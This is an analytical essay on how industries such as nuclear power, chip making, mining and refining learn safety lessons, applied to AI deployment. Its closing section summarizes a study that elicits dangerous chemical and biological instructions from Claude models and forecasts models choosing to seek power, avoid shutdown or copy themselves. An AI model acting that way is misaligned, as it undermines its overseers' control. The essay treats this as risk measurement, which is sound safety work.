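Nuclear power plants are high-stakes and few in number, and their builders learned mainly by building the same model again. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors’ construction costs*, compared costs in France and the United States, using 128 observations in which each pair of French reactors counts as one. Other things equal, the second reactor of a model cost 12.4 percent less than the first if the same firm managed the construction of both. A firm's experience with other models did not significantly reduce its costs, and neither did other firms' experience with the same model. Experience with other models was associated with longer construction, which raised costs.

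These gains from repetition were small compared with the overall rise in costs. In France, the cost per unit of capacity more than doubled between reactors completed in 1980 and 2000. In the United States, it rose almost fourteenfold between one reactor completed in 1972 and another completed in 1989. France built fewer reactor variants, and a single firm, the state utility EDF, managed them all. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel think this helped France contain costs.

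Regulation complicates the comparison. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites an estimate that 72 percent of the increase in US costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and regulatory review. Regulators sometimes required design changes during construction, which could have hidden much of what builders were learning. France and the US may also be unusual. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* reports that earlier studies of French and US costs covered less than a third of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010.

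The reactor study also shows that learning to build cheaply is different from learning to build safely. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel used patents to measure innovation and found that more innovation went with higher costs. They explain that most of the innovation was meant to satisfy safety authorities, so reactors became both safer and more expensive. Costs alone don't measure this kind of learning, so weak transfer of cost savings between reactor models doesn't prove that safety lessons failed to transfer. A lesson about how a valve fails can apply to every reactor with that valve, even if each model needs its own construction plan.

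Standardization also creates a problem for safety that it doesn't create for costs. A builder of identical reactors can reuse what it knows, but the reactors also share any undiscovered flaw. AI developers face an extreme form of this problem because every copy of a model is the same.

### What predicts transfer

Shared tasks are the most consistent predictor of transfer. *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) examines a factory that made five generations of one family of high-technology components over ten years, along with other products of quite different shapes and uses. Knowledge passed rapidly from older to newer generations of the main family, and productivity improved when the factory made several generations at the same time. The study found no significant transfer between the main family and the other products.

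Egelman and colleagues found that experience carried over between similar products with overlapping lifetimes. OpenAI expects each AI system to resemble its predecessor, so this is some of the best evidence in favor of iterative deployment. But the factory they studied also made thousands of variations to suit individual buyers, and productivity fell as these multiplied. An AI company whose customers each connect a model to their own tools and data may have a similar problem, even if the model hardly changes.

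Experience on one task can hurt performance on a dissimilar one. Egelman and colleagues describe negative transfer, in which workers apply what they learned on one product to another where it is wrong. They add that researchers who overlook it may mistake it for forgetting. Incomplete transfer had a similar effect in the aircraft data. When Benkard assumed that all experience carried over to the L-1011-500, the estimated share of experience surviving a year dropped from 61 to about 55 percent, because part of the new model's cost was wrongly attributed to forgetting.

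Recent experience seems more useful than older experience, though studies disagree about how quickly experience fades. Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, found that chip makers were more likely to adopt a new process technology if they had production experience with the generation just before it, but found no evidence that experience with older generations helped. Adoption doesn't guarantee success, but firms presumably adopt what they expect to be able to run. Disuse also affects whole industries. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020), recent nuclear projects in OECD countries had to rebuild suppliers' capabilities after a long pause in construction.

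Estimates of forgetting vary widely. Two studies before Benkard's, one of wartime shipbuilding and one of service franchises, implied that only 5 to 15 percent of experience remained after a year. Levitt and colleagues estimated that the car plant they studied lost 3 to 7 percent of its experience each week, but accounting for forgetting barely improved the fit of their learning curve, so the evidence for forgetting there is weak. Egelman and colleagues found no forgetting in the factory they studied.

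Much of this range may come from where organizations keep their knowledge. Benkard notes that aircraft manufacturing, shipbuilding and franchises all depend heavily on labor and have high turnover, so experience leaves with the workers. Siebert argues that forgetting matters less in industries that rely on expensive equipment, such as chip making, although he does not measure it separately. The car plant fits this pattern, since Levitt and colleagues calculated from its absence records that holding absences to the level of the plant's better weeks would have reduced defects by only about 1 percent.

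AI safety work probably falls between the airliner and the car plant in how much knowledge it loses when staff leave. An automated test or filter keeps running after the engineer who wrote it leaves, but the engineer's judgment about which odd results deserve a week of investigation may be lost. Companies can reduce that loss by putting more of what their staff know into tests, tools and written procedures. This should help new employees oversee an existing system, as it helped the car plant's second shift. It is less likely to prepare anyone for a new kind of system, because the plant's third model had a high defect rate despite the existing equipment and procedures.

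## Transfer between firms and sectors

The car plant's second shift learned from colleagues in the same building, but a hospital that installs an AI agent has to learn from a software company or from other hospitals. It can hire people who have done similar work elsewhere, or rely on suppliers that see what goes wrong at many customers. It can also read published findings, follow rules that a regulator wrote after other organizations failed, or join a scheme whose members agree to share what they know. New employees bring habits and hunches that nobody has written down, which the hospital can't get from a report limited to what its author thought worth recording and was willing to admit.

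### Learning from rivals

The best recent measurements come from contract chip making, where companies such as Nvidia design chips and pay factories called foundries to make them. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) uses 17,089 survey responses in which chip designers reported their orders and the prices they paid between 2004 and 2019. The responses give the foundry's country but not its name, so the study treats each country as a single firm. This is a fair approximation for Taiwan and China, which each have one dominant company.

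The study counts a foundry's experience with a technology as

H = 1 + Y_own + α·Y_other + μ·Y_world

where Y_own is the foundry's past output of that technology, Y_other is its past output of other technologies, and Y_world is what foundries in other countries have made of the same technology. The estimate of μ is 0.14. A foundry therefore learns about seven times as much from a unit it makes itself as from one made abroad, a wider gap than the threefold one Irwin and Klenow found between firms making memory chips. But, as with memory chips, the others' combined output is often so large that a foundry probably gains more from it than from its own.

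Newcomers benefit most from spillovers. Suppose one foundry has made 1,000 units of a new chip and a second, in another country, is about to start. With the study's learning rate of 22 percent, and all else equal, the second foundry's first unit would cost about twice as much as the first foundry's next one, compared with twelve times as much without any spillover.

Much of this depends on how one interprets latecomers' prices. Taiwan and Japan usually led, and their prices started high and fell fast. Foundries in other countries entered later at lower prices, which then fell slowly. If one ignores spillovers, latecomers seem to learn very little. Goldberg and colleagues estimate a learning rate of only 4.5 percent when they leave out every kind of transfer, 12 percent when they allow for transfer between technologies within a foundry, and 22 percent when they add transfer across borders.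 Government subsidies for early production could also have caused the low entry prices. The study can't rule this out, though the same pattern appears in every country that entered late.

The estimate of α is 0.18, so a foundry's own work on a different technology is worth only slightly more to it than foreign work on the same one. The formula has no term for foreign work on a different technology, which is closer to the case of a hospital learning from a chatbot company's experience. If the two losses multiplied, a unit of the chatbot company's experience would be worth about 0.025, or one-fortieth, of a unit of the hospital's own. This figure is a guess, since nobody in the study measured such a case, but it gives an idea of how quickly experience could lose value when both the firm and the product change.

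Goldberg and colleagues can't tell from their data how the knowledge spreads, but they suspect it is mainly through shared suppliers and customers. If a foundry and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips, improve a step in the process together, ASML's engineers will know about it when they next visit a competing foundry. Chip designers order from foundries in several countries and take specifications from one to the next. Foreign investment, joint research, licensing and the hiring of engineers may also contribute.

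Companies can close most of these channels. The study found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and it attributes China's trouble in reaching the frontier partly to poorer access to that technology. On this account, spillovers are "neither automatic nor inevitable", so anyone designing a safety policy that relies on them has to consider who would share the knowledge and why.

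During the Second World War, many American shipyards built ships for the same customer, the federal government. Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, found that each yard gained little from any one ship built elsewhere. In total, however, learning from other yards was a significant source of productivity growth, and may have contributed more than each yard's own experience. Wartime productivity also rose for reasons other than learning on the job, so the size of both effects is open to dispute.

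Thousands of small lessons can add up to lower costs, but a dangerous flaw may appear only once, at one firm. If other firms miss that report, no amount of routine output can make up for it.

### What stays behind

Some of the skill people acquire in one workplace does not transfer to another. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons in Pennsylvania who operated at more than one hospital. Patients were less likely to die if their surgeon had recently done more operations at the hospital treating them. Additional operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. Huckman and Pisano suggest that surgeons perform better when they know a hospital's staff, team structures and routines.

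Later records from Massachusetts, covering 12,983 admissions for bypass surgery, support this only in part. The pairing of surgeon and hospital affected practices during the operation and the medication patients went home with. But patients and hospitals accounted for almost all the variation in deaths within 30 days or a year that the analysis had left unexplained. The Pennsylvania result may therefore overstate how much of a surgeon's ability to keep patients alive does not carry over to another hospital. It is still a reason not to assume that an AI agent with a good record on one ward will do as well on another, where the staff may check its work differently.

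Farmers can see their neighbors' results but can't always tell whether those results apply to their own land. *Social Learning in a Heterogeneous Population* (Munshi, 2004) compared Indian wheat and rice growers as new high-yield varieties of both crops spread during the Green Revolution. Wheat growers responded strongly to their neighbors' results, while rice growers responded much less and experimented more on their own land. Conditions vary more in rice-growing areas, and the new rice varieties were sensitive to features of a farm that neighbors could not observe, so a rice grower whose neighbor's crop failed had no good way to tell whether the seed or the field was the cause.

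In terms of Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, a neighbor's result is evidence about the best setting for the neighbor's field, and the rice grower doesn't know how much that differs from the best setting for their own. A bank has much the same problem when it hears that another bank's payment agent has run for a year without trouble. The news is more useful if the other bank also describes the agent's permissions, its approval rules and the payments it was never allowed to make. Without such details, the bank has to experiment for itself, as the rice growers did, which is a poor option for a payment system even if it is tolerable for a field of rice.

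Evidence on transfer between distant sectors is very thin. The studies of chips and ships compare firms making the same product, and Egelman and colleagues found no significant transfer even between dissimilar products in one factory. Individual practices do transfer between sectors, as when surgeons took the idea of a safety checklist partly from aviation. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported that the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent after eight hospitals in eight cities introduced one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) covered 101 hospitals and found a fall from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. A checklist is easy to copy, but whether surgical teams actually stop and talk at the steps it lists depends on the hospital.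 That may explain the difference, though the two studies also covered very different hospitals.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

An instructive failure of transfer happened between two nuclear plants with reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox. In both reactors, high pressure kept the cooling water liquid far above its normal boiling point. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, maintained this pressure. If the pressure rose too high, a relief valve on top of the tank was supposed to open, let out steam, and close again. Operators had no gauge for the water level around the reactor core, so they estimated it from the level in the pressurizer.

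On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The coolant heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened and stuck. As coolant escaped, the pressure fell until water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. Its gauge showed a rising level while the reactor was losing water. The operators concluded that the system was overfull and shut off the flow from the emergency pumps, which had started automatically to replace the lost water.

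Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that five licensed operators either took part in this decision or went along with it. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they closed a second valve and stopped the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent power, and there were no serious consequences.

Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated, and over the next seven months engineers and officials at three organizations worked out much of what operators elsewhere needed to know. Derivan reproduces the story of the first attempt to get guidance to those operators. On November 1, 1977, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer named Kelly wrote a memo proposing guidelines on when operators could stop the emergency pumps, but he asked colleagues for their thoughts, not for a decision. Nine days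 later a colleague named Walters, who had consulted the training department, replied that the Davis-Besse operators had acted as their training required. Walters assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move together in a leak, although they had just moved in opposite directions at Davis-Besse.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) described later attempts to raise the problem. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. The following month a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox asked for more precise instructions to operators. The company's files included an assessment that, at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. In April an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, sent Babcock & Wilcox an analysis of this same combination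 of rising level and falling pressure. The company took nine months to answer. The NRC and its advisory committee on reactor safety also received the analysis.

None of them told the utilities that ran the reactors. The President's Commission said the senior engineer's warning "fell between the cracks" and concluded that heeding it could have prevented the accident. By then, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its customers about those failures either. A utility that had seen one stuck valve could take it for bad luck, because only the manufacturer could see all nine failures.

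On March 28, 1979, the same sequence began at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, this time near full power. The relief valve stuck open for more than two hours. Operators again trusted the pressurizer level and cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water no longer covered much of the core for long periods, and the metal cladding failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if operators had not cut the emergency flow.

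### Why nobody passed it on

Watching the news that week, Derivan could not believe that Three Mile Island's operators did not know what had happened to him. He rejects the label "operator error." He points out that about a dozen operators at two plants made the same decision eighteen months apart because the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had trained them never to let the pumps fill the pressurizer completely. An operator who broke that rule would fail the manufacturer's certification exam. He thinks the company could not pass on the lesson because it had never understood how the reactor behaved when steam leaked from the top of the pressurizer.

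Derivan is persuasive about the training, which the President's Commission also faulted. His explanation of why no warning was sent is less convincing. Walters clearly misunderstood the event in November 1977, but the Tennessee Valley Authority's analysis addressed the behavior that had misled everyone, and the manufacturer had it for almost a year before the accident. By then a correct warning existed, but someone needed to have the job of sending it. Derivan also suspects that the investigators softened their conclusions to avoid implicating the manufacturer in a lawsuit, though he says this is speculation.

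Blaming individuals made the lesson harder to see. According to Derivan, the NRC's regional office disliked the plant's report because the report did not call shutting down the pumps an error. If five trained people make the same mistake together, every plant that uses the same training has a problem, but other plants have little reason to change anything when a regulator blames only those five people.

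The regulator, the NRC, was also focused on a different kind of accident, large breaks in cooling pipes, even though a major government-sponsored study in 1974 had found that small leaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review by the US Congress's auditors of eight investigations into the accident, found that the NRC had long known of many of the deficiencies but considered most of them unimportant, given its approach to licensing and design. Regulators can neglect a published finding for years if it concerns a type of accident they aren't focused on.

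Even a clear warning might still not have reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The technical analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background and no instruction in how to screen them. Forwarding a summary could take months, and the person in the training department who reviewed the summaries often left them for several months more. Operators received one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants. The utility also had trouble learning from events at its own plant. About a year before the accident, the plant's relief valve had stuck open, and the utility responded by installing an indicator light in the control room. The light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, but during the accident the operators saw it and believed the valve was shut.

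Davis-Besse is the sort of event that advocates of gradual deployment hope for. A hidden flaw appeared when the stakes were low, experts investigated, and several of them drew the right conclusion. The two reactors shared a manufacturer, a type of valve and a misguided training program, so differences between products can't explain why the lesson failed to transfer. Three of the four steps a lesson must pass through went reasonably well, but the knowledge never reached the reactor operators.

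### The nuclear industry's repair

In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do a job that nobody had done. INPO collects event reports from all plants, picks out the ones that matter elsewhere, and sends the plants recommendations. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other utilities, check whether a plant has acted on them. According to *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), the utilities accepted this because each of them knew after Three Mile Island that an accident at any plant could ruin the business for all of them.

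David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, found that the risk of unplanned outages, or shutdowns the operators did not schedule, fell at US plants after the accident. Most unplanned outages do no harm, so their frequency reflects how smoothly plants run more than the chance of a meltdown. But both incidents described above began with an unexpected loss of cooling water, and fewer such disturbances mean fewer chances for something else to go wrong.

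It is much harder to say how much of the credit belongs to sharing, because so much else changed. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a natural experiment that suddenly and permanently tightened NRC regulation, while state regulators increasingly refused to let utilities pass operating costs on to customers. The average refueling shutdown lengthened from 8 weeks to more than 14. Plants do much of their maintenance during those shutdowns, so the extra time alone would make later breakdowns less likely. Isolating the effect of sharing would require comparing plants that received INPO's recommendations with similar plants that did not, but there were none because every US nuclear utility joined.

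Accidents on the scale of Three Mile Island get public investigations. Blandford and May, in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, note that less severe incidents and anomalies have had much less attention, although some taught the industry a great deal. A standing organization should help most with these smaller events, such as a stuck valve at 9 percent power, because they don't lead to presidential commissions.

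The system still failed occasionally, including once at Davis-Besse itself. In 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. Other plants had already reported acid corrosion and cracks in the same kind of fitting. This time the warnings had reached Davis-Besse, but its managers did not believe they applied to their own reactor. The NRC's own Davis-Besse task force concluded that year that the regulator, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up relevant operating experience properly.

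### Other organizations' accidents

Research on railroads, airlines and mines is more hopeful, though some firms learn from others much more readily than the rest. In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) followed US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was close to its target, the railroad learned mainly from its own experience. As the rate moved away from the target, in either direction, the railroad learned less from its own operations and accidents and more from those of other railroads.

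A company satisfied with its safety record may be the least inclined to study the records of other companies. This is a problem for AI because a clean record in low-stakes uses would make a company satisfied before it moved to high-stakes ones.

In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied US airlines between 1983 and 1997. They found that specialist airlines benefited when their own past accidents and incidents had varied causes, which pushed them to look for deeper explanations than pilot error. Generalist airlines learned instead from outside sources, including other airlines' experience. In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Madsen (2009) studied American coal mines and found that companies became better at preventing disasters both after their own disasters and after those at other companies' mines.

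These studies infer learning from a fall in accident rates after earlier accidents, but better equipment or new regulations could produce some of the same pattern. A regulation written after a competitor's disaster is also a way for lessons to pass between firms, whether mine managers read the accident report or only obeyed the resulting rule. Federal agencies required all three industries to report accidents, so at least the basic facts of each accident were hard to keep private. The findings therefore may not carry over to an industry where companies choose what to disclose.

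### What AI companies share

AI is still mostly an industry of that second kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the monitoring of AI models after release as largely voluntary, fragmented and weakly standardized. Anthropic and OpenAI have published broad, anonymized statistics on how people use their models, but disclosure across the industry is limited. Developers keep logs and collect user feedback in inconsistent ways, and sharing this data raises privacy problems. Nobody has to contribute to public collections of harmful incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, and their records are hard to combine.

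This arrangement gives no one an overview of failures across firms like the one Babcock & Wilcox had of its nine stuck valves. A bank whose agent sends one payment to the wrong account will probably just correct the payment. If twenty banks have had the same problem, the cause is more likely to be the model or the developer's setup instructions. Ziosi and colleagues note that reporting flaws to a central body could help regulators and civil society groups recognize such patterns.

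Some reporting is now compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the authorities. But reports to government do not necessarily reach the people who could use them. The NRC had a report on the September 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, but the operators at Three Mile Island did not learn of it. California's office is to publish anonymized summaries from 2027, which may reveal trends but will hardly be detailed enough for a hospital to work out which setting to change. Most of the events that must be reported under the California law involve death, injury or a catastrophic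 risk that has materialized, so an AI equivalent of the Davis-Besse incident, which harmed nobody, might not qualify.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI companies, agreed in 2025 to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Hospitals, banks and police forces are not members, though they will often be the first to see how a failure unfolds.

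AI developers have a great advantage over reactor manufacturers because they can often correct a flaw in a model they host for every customer at once, without customers having to read a memo. The developer is a shared supplier, like ASML in chip making, but more powerful. This is the best reason to expect lessons to spread further in AI than they did between nuclear plants. Such central fixes work for faults in the model or its filters, but they would not have helped much in 1977, when the plants needed new instructions for their operators. The comparable lessons in AI concern what permissions to give an agent, which of its reports to distrust, and when a person should step in.

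AI companies also have weaker incentives to report failures candidly than nuclear utilities had. The utilities mostly held regional monopolies, so a candid report lost them few customers. AI companies compete for the same buyers, and a detailed account of a failure can embarrass the company, help a rival or show an attacker how to repeat it. Delaying publication until a fix is ready partly reduces the risk from attackers, and sharing reports confidentially partly reduces the other two risks. But confidential reports help only those who receive them, and every customer that runs the model with its own tools and staff may need the warning. Each customer would also need someone who can tell which warnings apply. At Three Mile Island, analysts did that job without being trained for it.

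## Whether minor incidents teach about major ones

Reports of minor incidents help prevent disasters only if the incidents have something in common with the disasters. The stuck-valve incident at Davis-Besse did, because the same sequence of events later wrecked the core at Three Mile Island. Many safety managers have assumed that minor incidents usually resemble major ones since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Heinrich estimated from insurance records that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle, with the major injury at the top, and call it Heinrich's triangle.

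According to the triangle, minor and major accidents occur in a steady ratio and have the same causes. If both claims are true, a company can reduce its many minor accidents and expect major ones to fall in proportion. An AI company could then reduce the risk an agent poses to a hospital's records by reducing the wrong answers its chatbot gives.

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original data are not available. Later versions use other numbers. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes one with 600 unsafe acts, 30 near misses, 10 minor injuries and one major injury. Almost any accident statistics will form some kind of triangle, because severe harm is rarer than mild harm. The shape therefore doesn't show that minor and major accidents have the same causes, or that the ratio between them will stay the same when a company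 tries to change it.

Suppose that over ten years a plant has 1,000 slips and 10 gas leaks, and that on average one slip in 1,000 and one leak in 10 kills someone. The plant then has 1,010 incidents and two expected deaths. If its managers halve the number of slips while poor maintenance doubles the number of leaks, the plant will look safer to them because incidents fall by almost half, to 520, even though expected deaths rise to 2.5.

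### Evidence from mines

The largest test of the triangle comes from American mines, which must report even some events that hurt nobody, such as roof falls. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. The table gives the odds ratio for each kind of incident, which is the factor by which one more such incident multiplied the odds of a death the next year.

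| Incident in the previous year | Considered alone | Allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Yorio and Moore found that every kind of mine incident predicted deaths when considered alone, but much of this was because mines with more people at work have more of every kind of accident. After they adjusted for hours worked and for the other kinds of incident, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths. Disabling injuries still did, and events that injured nobody did slightly.

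Surprisingly, harmless events predict deaths better than injuries do. Yorio and Moore offer an explanation, which they call speculative. About three-quarters of the 22,140 harmless events were unplanned falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face, and many of these could have killed anyone standing below. Even when they hurt no one, such rockfalls have more to do with how miners die than a minor injury like a sprained wrist does.

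Yorio and Moore also grouped the mines by how many workdays their injuries had cost, and found something closer to a triangle. Allowing for hours worked, mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year as mines that lost none, and mines that lost 17 to 100 days had 1.75 times the odds. Mines that lost 16 or fewer days were no different from those that lost none. But they tried various groupings before choosing these, which makes a clear pattern easier to find. They concluded that no fixed ratio exists.

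Yorio and Moore do think that a mine with fewer minor incidents should have fewer deaths, by "a decline of an unknown proportion". Their data are better evidence that minor incidents predict deaths than that preventing minor incidents prevents deaths. A badly run mine may have many injuries and many deaths, so one predicts the other, but a campaign against sprained wrists might leave the roof as dangerous as before. Yorio and Moore did not study whether the incidents and the deaths had the same causes. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a later analysis of the same government databases, also found that less severe incidents can predict deaths in the following year, with similar caveats.

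National figures count against the idea that serious injuries decline in proportion to minor ones. ISHN's *Accidents just happen*, a trade magazine article, reports that minor injuries in the United States fell over a decade while serious and fatal injuries stayed level or rose. Some of the fall could come from employers reporting fewer of the minor injuries that occurred, but such underreporting would also make the count of minor injuries a poor guide to serious ones.

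Studies that directly compare the causes of minor and major accidents have given mixed results. Yorio and Moore cite work by Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) as evidence that accidents of different severity have different causes. They also cite a study of British railways by Wright and van der Schaaf (2004), which found that the causes were consistent. Linda Bellamy's analysis of Dutch accidents, *Exploring the Relationship Between Major Hazard, Fatal and Non-Fatal Accidents Through Outcomes and Causes* (2015), suggests how both findings could be right. She found that minor accidents can help a company prevent major ones if they involve the same type of hazard. For example, studying small gas leaks can help prevent explosions, and studying falls from low ladders can help prevent falls from high ones. This would also explain why rockfalls predicted deaths in mines when most injuries did not.

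### Texas City

The injury statistics at BP's Texas City refinery barely reflected one of its hazards. On March 23, 2005, operators restarting a processing unit overfilled a tall distillation tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack, formed a vapor cloud and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. On the advice of federal investigators, BP paid for an independent review of its five US refineries, led by former secretary of state James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined how BP managed safety but did not investigate the causes of the explosion, which others were examining.

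The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, excessive pressure, corrosion and equipment failures, which can lead to fires and explosions. BP had worked hard on personal safety and improved it significantly. Before the explosion, it also relied mainly on injury rates to judge process safety, and it took their decline as a sign that its refineries were controlling the risk of explosions acceptably. The panel concluded that this created "a false sense of confidence". Other companies also used injury rates this way.

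Slips and explosions at a refinery have different causes and need different precautions. A worker can see a wet floor and step around it, and boots, handrails and tidy walkways remove most of the remaining danger. None of these affects the pressure in a tower. Preventing an explosion depends on gauges, alarms, relief valves, inspections and procedures, and a worker walking past can't see that a pipe has corroded from the inside or that an alarm no longer works. A refinery can therefore get better at preventing one kind of accident while getting worse at preventing the other.

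Explosions also tend to require several safeguards to fail together, which makes them rare even at a badly run plant. Suppose three independent safeguards stand between a fault and an explosion, and each fails once in 100 times. All three fail together once in a million faults. If neglect makes each safeguard fail once in ten times, all three fail together once in a thousand faults. An explosion is then a thousand times more likely, but the plant may still run for years without one. Testing each safeguard 100 times would reveal the problem, because about ten tests of each would fail instead of one.

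BP had some of this more useful data. The Baker Panel found that the company tracked several measures relevant to process safety but apparently did not understand or accept what they indicated about the risk of a major accident. Equipment inspections and tests were overdue. Serious process incidents at BP's site in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000 had already exposed many of the same weaknesses, but BP had not fully applied the lessons in the United States. Investigations of near misses often stopped at superficial causes, and the panel thought that staff probably reported too few of them. Managers combined the figures as reports moved up the company, so executives no longer saw each refinery's results separately.

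The panel also warned against taking comfort from periods without accidents, when people lose track of how their safety systems were meant to work and begin to accept departures from procedure. "People can forget to be afraid," it wrote. It recommended that BP monitor its safeguards as well as its accidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal investigator, also called for new indicators of safety performance.

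An AI company could easily repeat BP's mistake. It could reduce a chatbot's wrong answers, clumsy translations and needless refusals without making an agent any less likely to delete a hospital's records. To reduce that risk, it would help to count how often agents try to exceed their permissions, how often a monitor misses a violation that testers have planted, and how often employees approve an agent's request without reading it. All of these happen in low-stakes deployments too, so a company that records them there can learn something about its safeguards even if nothing has gone wrong.

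### What a clean record proves

The value of an uneventful record depends on how long it is, and a simple formula gives the limit. If each use of a system has a probability p of serious failure, independent of the others, then the chance of n uses without one is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which so clean a record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

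The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. A million uses without a serious failure support the claim that the failure rate is below three in a million, but not a stronger claim. At 100 million uses a year, a rate of three in a million would mean 300 serious failures annually. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take three billion uses without a serious failure.

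Even this bound applies only to uses of the same kind. Suppose that a chatbot has answered a million questions without serious harm, and that 1,000 of them were about doses of medicine. For a hospital that wants advice on doses, only those 1,000 answers count, and the upper bound on the rate of serious harm is three in a thousand. The chatbot cannot make payments, so it has no safety record for them.

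The uses must also be independent. If a million requests come from 1,000 customers, and each customer sends nearly the same request every time, the record may provide little more evidence than 1,000 separate trials. And someone has to notice the failures. If users and staff detect only one serious failure in ten, a million uses without a detected failure support an upper bound of 30 serious failures per million uses.

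The 3/n bound is a worst case, and other evidence can justify more confidence. If a bridge has carried a million cars without collapsing, its true risk is lower than three collapses per million crossings, because engineers understand steel and can calculate the load it will bear. AI developers have much less theory of this kind, so the bound matters more to them.

### Forecasting rare behaviors

A clean record is more informative if one can measure how close each use came to failure, which is often possible for an AI model. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses today might succeed on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this to predict failures that no test has yet produced. For each request, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response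 will show the unwanted behavior. The highest probability found in a small test gives some indication of the highest probability to expect in a large deployment.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score decreases roughly linearly as the score increases. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to make forecasts for larger numbers of requests.

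As an invented example of what the line implies, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in a million (10^−6) chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes each further tenfold increase in requests will shrink it by a third again. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would then succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who tested 1,000 requests once each would probably have seen none of them succeed.

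Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have missed by far more. About a third of the forecasts were too low and so understated the risk. A simpler statistical method underestimated it 72 percent of the time.

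Jones and colleagues also forecast whether a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the instructions a developer gives the model for a particular application, such as sales or medicine. Their forecast of the highest probability of such a choice was off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the bad answer, it was off by 14 points. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior in open-ended work.

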